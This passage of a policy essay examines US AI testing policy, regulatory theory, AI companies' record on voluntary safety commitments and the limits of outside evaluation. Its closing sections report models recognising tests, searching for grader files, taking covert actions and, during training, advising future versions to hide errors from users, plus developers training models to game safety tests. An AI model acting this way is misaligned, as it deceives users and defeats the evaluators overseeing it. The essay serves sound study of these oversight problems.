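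The public has seen even less of the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, learned some of its contents from people familiar with it. It covers closed models that are "state of the art" and pose national security risks, but one of her sources said that officials had not clearly defined either term. A developer's own employees might have only limited access to a model during the review, so the scheme could affect internal use, which most earlier proposals had neglected.

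Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that the plan's main exemption is for lower-cost open models. It leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Nolan adds that not all American developers of open models see the exemption as a favour, because customers may prefer a closed model that appears to have government approval.

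Kingdon's theory best explains the form of the scheme. Mythos presented a problem, and CAISI's testing agreements and Anthropic's staged release were already available as solutions. The administration disliked regulation but could accept both as long as they stayed voluntary. If a test had revealed a danger for which nobody had prepared a remedy, the result might have led only to speeches.

The timing fits Baumgartner and Jones's account. AISI had tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023 and found them rising, while federal policy moved the other way. Then policy changed within eight weeks. The issue also moved to different officials. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security led the work on the framework, while the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, had only a consulting role. But a voluntary scheme is small compared with the bursts of change in their book,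 and the June export ban looks more like the disproportionate reaction they describe.

Sabatier can explain why the burst was small. The order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", so the administration had changed its methods but kept its central belief. Others also read the framework through their existing beliefs. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who called it a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected instead to the secrecy.

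Any of these theories is easy to fit to past events, so the next change will be a better test. If Congress makes testing compulsory in 2027 without any new alarm, only because the midterm elections changed who holds power, that would support Sabatier's theory. A sudden bipartisan law after another alarm like Mythos would support the other two.

### A regulator that can escalate

Most of what American developers do for safety is still voluntary. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explained why voluntary cooperation may depend on harsh penalties that regulators rarely use. A regulator who punishes every breach makes well-meaning companies defensive and spends heavily on lawyers. If she relies on persuasion alone, the worst companies will take advantage of her.

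Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was a pyramid of increasingly severe responses. The regulator starts with persuasion at the wide base and hopes to do most of her work there. She moves up one step if the company ignores her and comes back down if it begins to cooperate. The table compares their example with the closest powers that officials have over AI developers.

| Step | Ayres and Braithwaite's example | Closest power over AI developers |
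|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasion | Officials or evaluators ask for a change |
| 2 | Warning letter | The AI Office requests documents or orders a correction |
| 3 | Civil penalty | Fines under SB 53 or the EU AI Act |
| 4 | Criminal penalty | None in these laws |
| 5 | Suspension of a licence | Export controls, as in June 2026 |
| 6 | Loss of the licence | The European Commission recalls a model |

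Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company saves $10 million each time it skips a safety test. The regulator sends a warning the first time, fines the company $1 million the second time, and blocks a release the third time, which costs the company $200 million. Because the early penalties are mild, the company is $19 million ahead after two breaches. It will stop there if it thinks the chance of a block is above 5%, because its expected loss would then exceed the $10 million it would save by skipping another test. If the regulator could not block releases, the company could pay the fine every time and still gain $9 million per skipped test.

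The top of the pyramid can therefore influence a company without being used, as long as the company believes the threat. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will often find it politically impossible to use. The regulator needs the middle steps so that each escalation looks reasonable and the next one looks likely.

American federal policy in mid-2026 lacked those middle steps. It combined a voluntary scheme with no penalty and an export ban that cut off every customer's access to two models in one evening. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University whom Gao cites, describes the result as "soft compliance". In her view, a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. This probably helps explain why the companies at the August meeting agreed to the framework.

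But escalation improves a company's behaviour only if the company knows what it did wrong and how to fix it. Anthropic said the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the test that determines which models the scheme covers is classified. A developer facing such a regulator may learn to stay on good terms with officials rather than to build safer models.

Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that regulators who negotiate privately with the same companies for years will become too friendly with them. They wanted public-interest groups to have the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the same right to take a company to court. Evaluators and campaigners could fill this role for AI, but in August the White House showed the framework only to companies. In a post that Nolan quotes, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that rules meant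 to protect the public can't work if only the companies have read them.

### Promises at chemical plants

The chemical industry provides evidence about how voluntary promises work without penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association later required its members to adopt a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, covers years in which the association neither required outside inspections nor punished members that fell short.

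King and Lenox used the emissions that plants reported to a federal register from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggests they improved more slowly.

Members may have differed from non-members in ways that would have slowed their improvement even without the programme. But a dirty plant usually has more cheap improvements left to make, so we might have expected members to improve faster. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to account for such differences in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) by comparing members' plants with statistically similar plants outside the programme. They estimated that participation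 raised toxic pollution by about 16%.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies do keep such promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) follows American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel checked whether these plants' compliance then improved. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had a poor compliance record or had committed under an explicit threat of punishment.

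The result about explicit threats complicates the argument for combining levers. Regular inspection helped, but a direct threat may mainly have attracted companies that wanted to remove it. For AI, this favours routine testing over demands made in an emergency, and suggests that promises will do least to change the developers with the worst records.

Both pollution studies had a standard public measure of what each plant emitted, but nobody has a comparable measure of how carefully an AI developer tests for deception. This makes broken promises about testing harder to detect, so unsupervised promises may work even less well in AI.

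### From one company's policy to state audits

AI developers' promises now have some of the legal backing that Responsible Care lacked. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised safeguards for each of a series of "AI safety levels" modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries promised governments that they would publish such frameworks, and that they wouldn't develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Some missed the publication deadline and Anthropic later loosened its policy, but by then the format had spread well beyond one company.

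Laws on safety frameworks followed in stages. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gave the most advanced developers one recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which includes having a safety framework. Two months later, California required large developers to have frameworks and allowed the state to penalise companies that break their own.

This is close to what *Responsive Regulation* calls enforced self-regulation. A company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and the agency can then punish breaches as if the state had written the rules. The approval step, which California left out, matters because it prevents a company from setting itself an easy standard.

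Illinois added a different check, an independent yearly audit. Mondaq describes California's statute as a model for the Illinois law, which the state's House passed unanimously. On the day of that vote, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it had designed to match the new state laws. Company policies had shaped those laws, so the influence now ran in both directions.

Legal backing made the promises harder to abandon but didn't preserve all of them. The companies in Seoul promised to stop if they could not control a risk. SB 53 doesn't require this, so a Californian developer has to stop only if its own framework requires it.

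### How voluntary action can keep stronger law away

The same history can look like a success for the companies. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why, using a model in which companies act first and the public then decides whether to campaign for a law.

Suppose a strict law would bring the public benefits worth $100 million, and campaigning for it would cost $30 million. If companies do nothing, a successful campaign leaves the public $70 million better off. But companies can act first by adopting voluntary measures worth $71 million to the public. The law would then add only $29 million in benefits, less than the cost of the campaign, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up $1 million better off than if it had campaigned and won, because it avoided the $30 million cost, but it has $29 million less protection.

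If the campaign would cost $60 million, companies need to offer only $41 million. A well-organised public therefore gets better voluntary measures, even when no law passes. Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in American data on toxic emissions, which companies cut more in states where conservation groups had more members. This is good evidence that a threat of regulation makes companies act, but much weaker evidence that their action then prevented a law.

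The model's result is also fairly favorable to companies, since the public comes out slightly ahead. The public may not come out ahead in AI, because the model assumes that voluntary measures last. A factory that has fitted a filter to its chimney will probably keep it, but an AI company can drop a commitment by deleting a sentence from its safety policy. Much of the harm may also fall on people who had no say in the campaign, including people in other countries.

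Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, apply the argument to safety research. They point out that companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support their own promises but too immature to support a law. In 2023 OpenAI urged the government to help develop evaluation methods it called "nascent". When California was considering SB 1047 in 2024, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary system look more credible, and companies fund much of that research. Yew and Judge compare the process to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire cannot spread across it.

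The companies' two claims are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because a test can be good enough to guide a policy that a company may revise next month and still be too crude to write into a statute. Yew and Judge also accept that the techniques may work as protection. Their evidence is mostly companies' own writing, which shows that companies used the argument but not that it persuaded legislators to give way. Amodei also later asked for regulators who can block a release, which fits poorly with a plan to avoid binding law.

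OpenAI's strategy makes their worry more specific. Gao reports that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wanted California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws, and Congress then to adopt the result as a single national standard in place of state rules. That would give every state the protection that three have now. But those three laws grew out of frameworks that the companies wrote, so if Congress copied them and barred states from going further, it could turn the companies' early practice into a legal maximum.

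### What would tell the two accounts apart

Both accounts imply that companies promise more when a law looks likely, so a burst of promises before a vote isn't evidence for one over the other. They differ on what happens next. If voluntary action mainly forestalls law, we would expect lobbyists to cite a company's promises as a reason to drop a bill, legislators to weaken the bill in response, and companies to relax their promises once a law no longer looks likely. If voluntary action is a foundation for law, we would expect later bills to require what companies already do and then add to it.

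The evidence from California is mixed. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and several companies published their first safety frameworks in the following months. Companies that cared only about that bill would have had little reason to publish them after the veto, but these companies had also promised frameworks at Seoul and knew that the EU's rules were coming. A year after the veto, California passed SB 53, so the frameworks had not prevented legislation on the same subject.

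The companies' own policies may have helped weaken the legislation. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits from 1 January 2026, and SB 53 requires none. The first compulsory audits will begin in Illinois on 1 January 2028, two years later than California's would have. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models, and he asked for rules based on empirical analysis of AI systems, which is close to the argument from immature science that Yew and Judge describe. However, he did not base the veto on the companies' own policies being good enough, as the simplest version of the forestalling account would lead us to expect he would.

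Lobbying letters, draft amendments and legislators' private notes would show more about whether companies' promises forestall law than the published laws do. Researchers could also compare how legislators treated different harms. If promises forestall law, legislators should have acted sooner and more strictly on harms about which companies had promised little. That comparison would need care, because legislators also act faster on harms that have already happened.

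The federal testing scheme could provide a cleaner case, since the voluntary version came first and the proposals to replace it are public. In Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the order and asked Congress to make its protections mandatory. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for clear federal rules in law. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge. So far, the scheme has not satisfied the people who were already asking for a law. It would be more revealing to know whether undecided members of Congress now think a law is less urgent.

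## Do companies keep voluntary promises when keeping them is costly?

A voluntary scheme can replace a law only if companies keep to it when it conflicts with their interests. AI developers have made many promises since 2023, but most required no immediate sacrifice, so the useful evidence comes from cases where keeping a promise would have delayed a product, exposed a weakness or helped a rival.

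### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises ranged from red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find dangerous behaviour) to using AI on problems such as climate change.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on how well their conduct matched these promises, counting only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the White House text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of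 the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. Different versions of the paper put the average at 52%, 53% or 54%. The most reliable figure is the 53.3% in the results section, because the individual scores add up to 256 points out of 480.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
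| Report publicly on models and their risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

The paper also gives two values for the last figure, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The whole difference comes from Palantir. The introduction lists it among 11 companies with no points for protecting model weights, but one table gives it all three points. The 17% figure is more consistent with the paper's statement that no company got full marks.

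The top score is inflated because half of the companies don't make models that produce sound or images, and most of those companies got the points anyway. The eight that do make such models averaged 83.9%, which is still higher than the score for any other promise.

The scores for public reporting show much the same gap as the Foundation Model Transparency Index. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps sell them, but only five published the results of safety evaluations. A company can put both in the same document, and anyone can check whether it has, so differences in effort or in the chance of getting caught probably explain little of the gap.

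### Silence, credit and vague wording

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had never promised to publish any, except through their promise to report publicly. A company that kept every promise but published evidence for only half of the indicators would score 50%. Secrecy is easier to defend for weight security than for most subjects, since a detailed description of the security measures might help an attacker. But at least one company earned each of the three points for weight security, so some disclosure was possible.

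High scores have the opposite problem, because a company may get credit for something it would have done anyway. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether anyone shared information about risks there.

The difference between earlier and later signers also suggests that the promises explain only part of the companies' conduct. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed two months later scored 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so two extra months can hardly explain the 24-point gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

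Vague wording also makes compliance easier. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, describes the same problem with bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report faults. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, even though the promise covered them, but that a bounty with many such exclusions arguably still complies. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on bounties, so either OpenAI had widened its programme by the end of 2024 or they applied a looser standard than Stein-Perlman did.

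The article also cites a case in which a promise conflicted with a launch date. According to the Washington Post, OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in one week, and staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one insider said. OpenAI could still claim to have red-teamed the model, because it had not promised testing of any particular length or thoroughness.

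### Seoul's deadline

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises. Each said it would hold back any model that exceeded the company's own risk thresholds and would publish its safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Most of the companies met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Naver published theirs by the Paris summit. xAI published only a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Mistral, in France, and Zhipu, in China, were among those that published nothing comparable in time.

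Sixteen companies produced about ten frameworks, which is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it, but the promise was also easy to keep. A small team can write a framework in some months, and the company chooses its own thresholds. In early 2025, most of those thresholds were beyond what the companies' models could do. Publishing on time is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would hold back a finished model.

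### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2023 Google promised the White House a report for every significant new public release, and in Seoul it promised to be open about how it was managing risks. On 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris summit, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, and within days made it free to use. It did not publish a safety report until 16 April, and the first version was only six pages long.

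Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. Sixty British legislators still signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing the company of breaking its promises. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reports concern among civil society groups that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments through "a novel way to release new models".

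Ordinarily, a company has released a model once anybody can use it for free. But neither set of promises defined a release or gave a deadline for the report, so Google had an argument, though a weak one. The delay may have done no harm here, but a report is most useful before the release, when its contents could still change the decision to release or at least warn customers.

OpenAI made a similar argument in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. Both companies could avoid a fairly easy duty, at least for a while, by deciding how to classify their own products.

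Hersey also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still keeping their promise to share models with government testers in the United States and Britain, though no law required them to. His article suggests that they did so partly to prevent strict rules.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Stopping work on a model costs far more than publishing a report about it. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer.

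Anthropic's promise always allowed exceptions. GovAI explains that under the original policy Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was much looser. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Many people still believed the promise was binding, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them.

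While it lasted, the policy seems to have changed what Anthropic built. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025 as part of a set of safeguards called ASL-3. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist and cost money to build and run. In the same month, Anthropic also made its security standard easier to meet by narrowing the range of insiders it had to protect against.

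Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic still commits to keeping its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, the company promised to publish a list of safety goals and a report on its overall risks every three to six months. It describes the safety goals as public goals, not "hard commitments".

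Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. The first was that tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials finished after more powerful models had appeared. The second reason was that governments had acted slowly, and the third was that no single company could put some of the future safeguards in place. For example, the research organisation RAND describes its own highest standard for securing model weights as "currently not possible".

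Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety promises worthless. GovAI's researchers also disliked the new policy at first, partly because a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They changed their minds because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also accepted that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

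GovAI has the stronger argument about honesty. Anthropic did not fail to pause when its policy required it to, since by its own account the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise beforehand, as it was free to do. But this makes little difference to anyone who had relied on the promise, because its value lay in binding the company once a pause became expensive. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it might be unable to meet the policy's later requirements alone, and had hoped that governments would have joined in by then.

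Version 3.4 still includes a narrower promise. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as necessary until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because of automated research. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this duty may seldom apply. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

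### Promises that depend on rivals

Other developers' frameworks include similar exceptions. OpenAI's applies when a rival lacks comparable protection. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month had a less direct exception. It counted a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could remove Meta's reason to hold back.

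Each exit clause is reasonable for the company that writes it, because one developer's restraint may achieve little if its rivals don't follow. Together, though, these clauses make the promises fragile. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer promises to keep a safeguard as long as all four of its rivals do, and that each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping it. The chance that all four keep it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so even a sincere developer has roughly a one in three chance of being released from its promise. The real chance could be higher or lower, because rivals respond to one another's decisions. If one drops a safeguard, the others gain a reason and a formal right to do the same.

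Whether a company starts with strong or weak safeguards also matters. GovAI points out that under Anthropic's old policy, the company started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals lagged. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. If nobody can tell what rivals are doing, the company would keep strong safeguards under the old policy but wouldn't add them under the new one.

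OpenAI must announce when it has lowered a safeguard, which makes lowering one harder because outsiders could at least respond to the admission.

### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 made promises that apply whatever their rivals do. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four things:

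- internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, and to stop them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

The signatories also agreed to meet to set shared standards and accepted that, as the technology develops, it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law.

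As written, the third and fourth items go further than anything in the 2023 promises, which did not mention the board. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, and none of the four items has a deadline. A company could therefore hire a friendly consultant in 2028 to review a narrow set of controls and claim to have complied. Sarah Myers West, a former Federal Trade Commission adviser, told the Associated Press that the new accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that the Biden-era promises included.

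The Associated Press asked the signatories what they were doing, and KSL published their answers. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. Meta pointed to updated standards for training, testing and release, and to work on how its board is organised. Google referred to a post by its chief executive about appropriate testing. Nvidia and SpaceXAI did not reply. The White House did not directly answer when asked how it would monitor the companies.

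By early December, the clearest progress was on outside evaluation. OpenAI had signed its agreements with four organisations, and METR had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic. The accord explains little of this progress, because both companies had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before signing it. OpenAI also already had an internal safety group and a board committee on safety. The accord may have had more effect on companies that had fewer safety measures in place, but those companies have given outsiders little information to judge by.

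Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the government has given a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the 120 days run from Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report is due at the start of February 2027. It could cover whether the accord's signatories have kept their promises, although the accord doesn't require them to tell the government.

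### Which promises held

Companies seem to keep promises that require little sacrifice and are specific and easy to check. The table compares six developer promises, including OpenAI's rule about models with "Critical" hacking ability.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Could outsiders check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (2023) | None, since it helps sales | Yes | All 16 companies did |
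| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Low | Yes | About ten of 16 did |
| Report on each significant release (2023) | Low, unless it delays a launch | Partly, since "significant" is vague | Google was three weeks late with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Protect model weights (2023) | High | Hardly | 11 of 16 companies published no evidence |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Very high | Partly | Anthropic withdrew it in 2026 |
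| Add safeguards at the "Critical" level (2023) | High | Partly | OpenAI paused some work and limited access |

Six cases are too few to show which of these qualities matters most, especially since the promises here that are easy to keep are mostly the ones outsiders can check. The comparison is also partly circular. When nobody can observe whether a company protects its weights, a study of public evidence will record a failure whatever the company does. The chemical companies in Responsible Care are more convincing evidence that unenforced promises can fail, because researchers could measure their emissions.

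Some results don't fit the pattern. Bug bounties are cheap for companies of this size and easy to announce, yet half of the 16 companies scored zero on them. None of the 16 earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI, which would have cost them little. Companies can still fail to keep a cheap promise if nobody inside the company needs it and nobody outside asks about it.

Companies also make costly decisions to hold back models without having promised to. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026, then delayed its next model in November. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although it had published no threshold that obviously required this. Commercial worries, staff pressure or fear of another incident may have mattered more than the companies' written commitments.

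OpenAI's "Critical" rule is the best evidence that a company can keep a costly promise, since OpenAI defined the level in advance and acted once it could not rule out that a model had reached it. Anthropic's promise to pause depended on judging whether safeguards were adequate, and the company found that it could not settle such questions by testing. The contrast suggests that a specific trigger can hold a company to a costly promise. However, the "Critical" rule was an easier test than a promise to give up a flagship model would be, because it required OpenAI to add safeguards but still allowed it to sell the model.

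## What evaluations change when nobody can compel a response

When OpenAI judged that Astra might be "Critical", it ran the tests itself, accepted the result and acted on it. Outside evaluators control fewer of those steps. They need access to the model and a test that measures what they think it measures. They also need permission to publish, unless they only want to warn the developer privately. Then the developer has to change something, and somebody has to check that the change worked.

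In 2025 testers at the US government's CAISI completed most of this chain without any power over OpenAI. They had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new security flaws that the testers found and at first thought attackers couldn't use. After more work, they built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says the collaboration let it fix such flaws quickly.

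OpenAI had an obvious reason to fix flaws that could have let a criminal impersonate its customers. Developers have less reason to welcome a finding that their argument for a model's safety is weak. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered poor evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR could publish this assessment, but nothing obliged Anthropic to redo the analysis.

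A chain like this can fail often even if most steps usually work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator has an 80% chance of getting enough access, a 70% chance of reaching a valid result and an 80% chance of publishing it. The developer responds to half of published findings with a fix, and somebody outside confirms 40% of those fixes. The chance that a planned test leads to a confirmed fix is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 9%.

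### Testing only the finished model

Until recently, companies called in outside reviewers only after finishing training a model, close to launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. By then, a serious finding could delay the launch, and the evaluator has little time to produce one. METR complained that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR thought more effort would have drawn better performance out of the model, and said that testing a model's capabilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

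OpenAI did sometimes give outside testers access earlier. It said in a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given testers early checkpoints of o3, copies saved partway through training, as well as the versions it was considering for launch. Testing early copies has the opposite weakness, because the developer goes on changing the model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a warning from outside testers of GPT-4 that they could not judge the launched model reliably without testing its final version and retraining it themselves.

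Testing at several stages would deal with both problems. UK AISI suggests testing a model when it outperforms the previous best model during training, when the developer later adds new tools or makes other large changes, and when outside research makes it more capable.

Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether models deceive their developers, wants outsiders to assess the training run too. An evaluator could read sensitive training records and publish only the conclusion, which would make the developer's claims more believable without revealing its methods. Training records can also show behaviour that tests of the finished model might miss. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors from users. OpenAI found and published this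 itself. An outsider with access only to the finished model would have had to guess to look for this behaviour.

### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92.

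Models also mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports awareness rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. Some models searched the test computer for files with names like "grader.py". Hobbhahn runs Apollo, which argues for deeper access, but the developers' own results are consistent with his.

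OpenAI and Apollo tried to train o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They taught both models to read and reason about a set of rules against such behaviour before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

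Some of the improvement may not hold outside the test, because the training also made the models remark more explicitly that they were probably being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions rose when researchers removed such remarks from a model's written reasoning and fell when they inserted them. OpenAI acknowledges that the models' awareness of being tested may have confounded the results.

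A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model deceives its user in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the evaluator will measure a deception rate of 2.8%, little more than a quarter of the true rate. If the tests are more realistic and the model recognises only 20% of them, the measured rate will be 8.2%.

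By early 2026 the problem had stopped at least one evaluation from reaching a conclusion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report that accompanies a model's release) reports that Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in early versions of the model. But because the model so often said it was being tested, Apollo thought it could learn little without much longer experiments. It declined to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one.

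Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They could then look for signs that the model recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. These methods are still immature, so white-box access improves the evidence without making it conclusive.

### Training to the test

Developers can also make a test worthless, deliberately or not. METR (2024) noted that an outside evaluator may worry that a developer has altered a model specifically to fail the evaluator's tasks and look less dangerous. A developer could also train a model to pass a safety test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which has tested whether models resist being shut down, says that only access to training data and test logs can show whether a company trained a model to do well on such a test.

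Evaluators can protect themselves by keeping some test questions secret, but running the tests on a developer's computers may reveal them to the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that both sides need privacy, the developer for its technology and the evaluator for her tests. Giving evaluators more access does not by itself keep their tests private.

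### What reaches the public

Amodei said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic had reportedly softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic said the account did not match all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the text of whole reports.

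The companies fear that an evaluator could pass trade secrets to a rival, which is reasonable when the same few organisations work for several developers. But the details a company most wants to hide can be the ones an evaluator needs to explain a risk. For example, a description of how a company trains its model may be valuable to a competitor and also be the main evidence that the training rewards deception.

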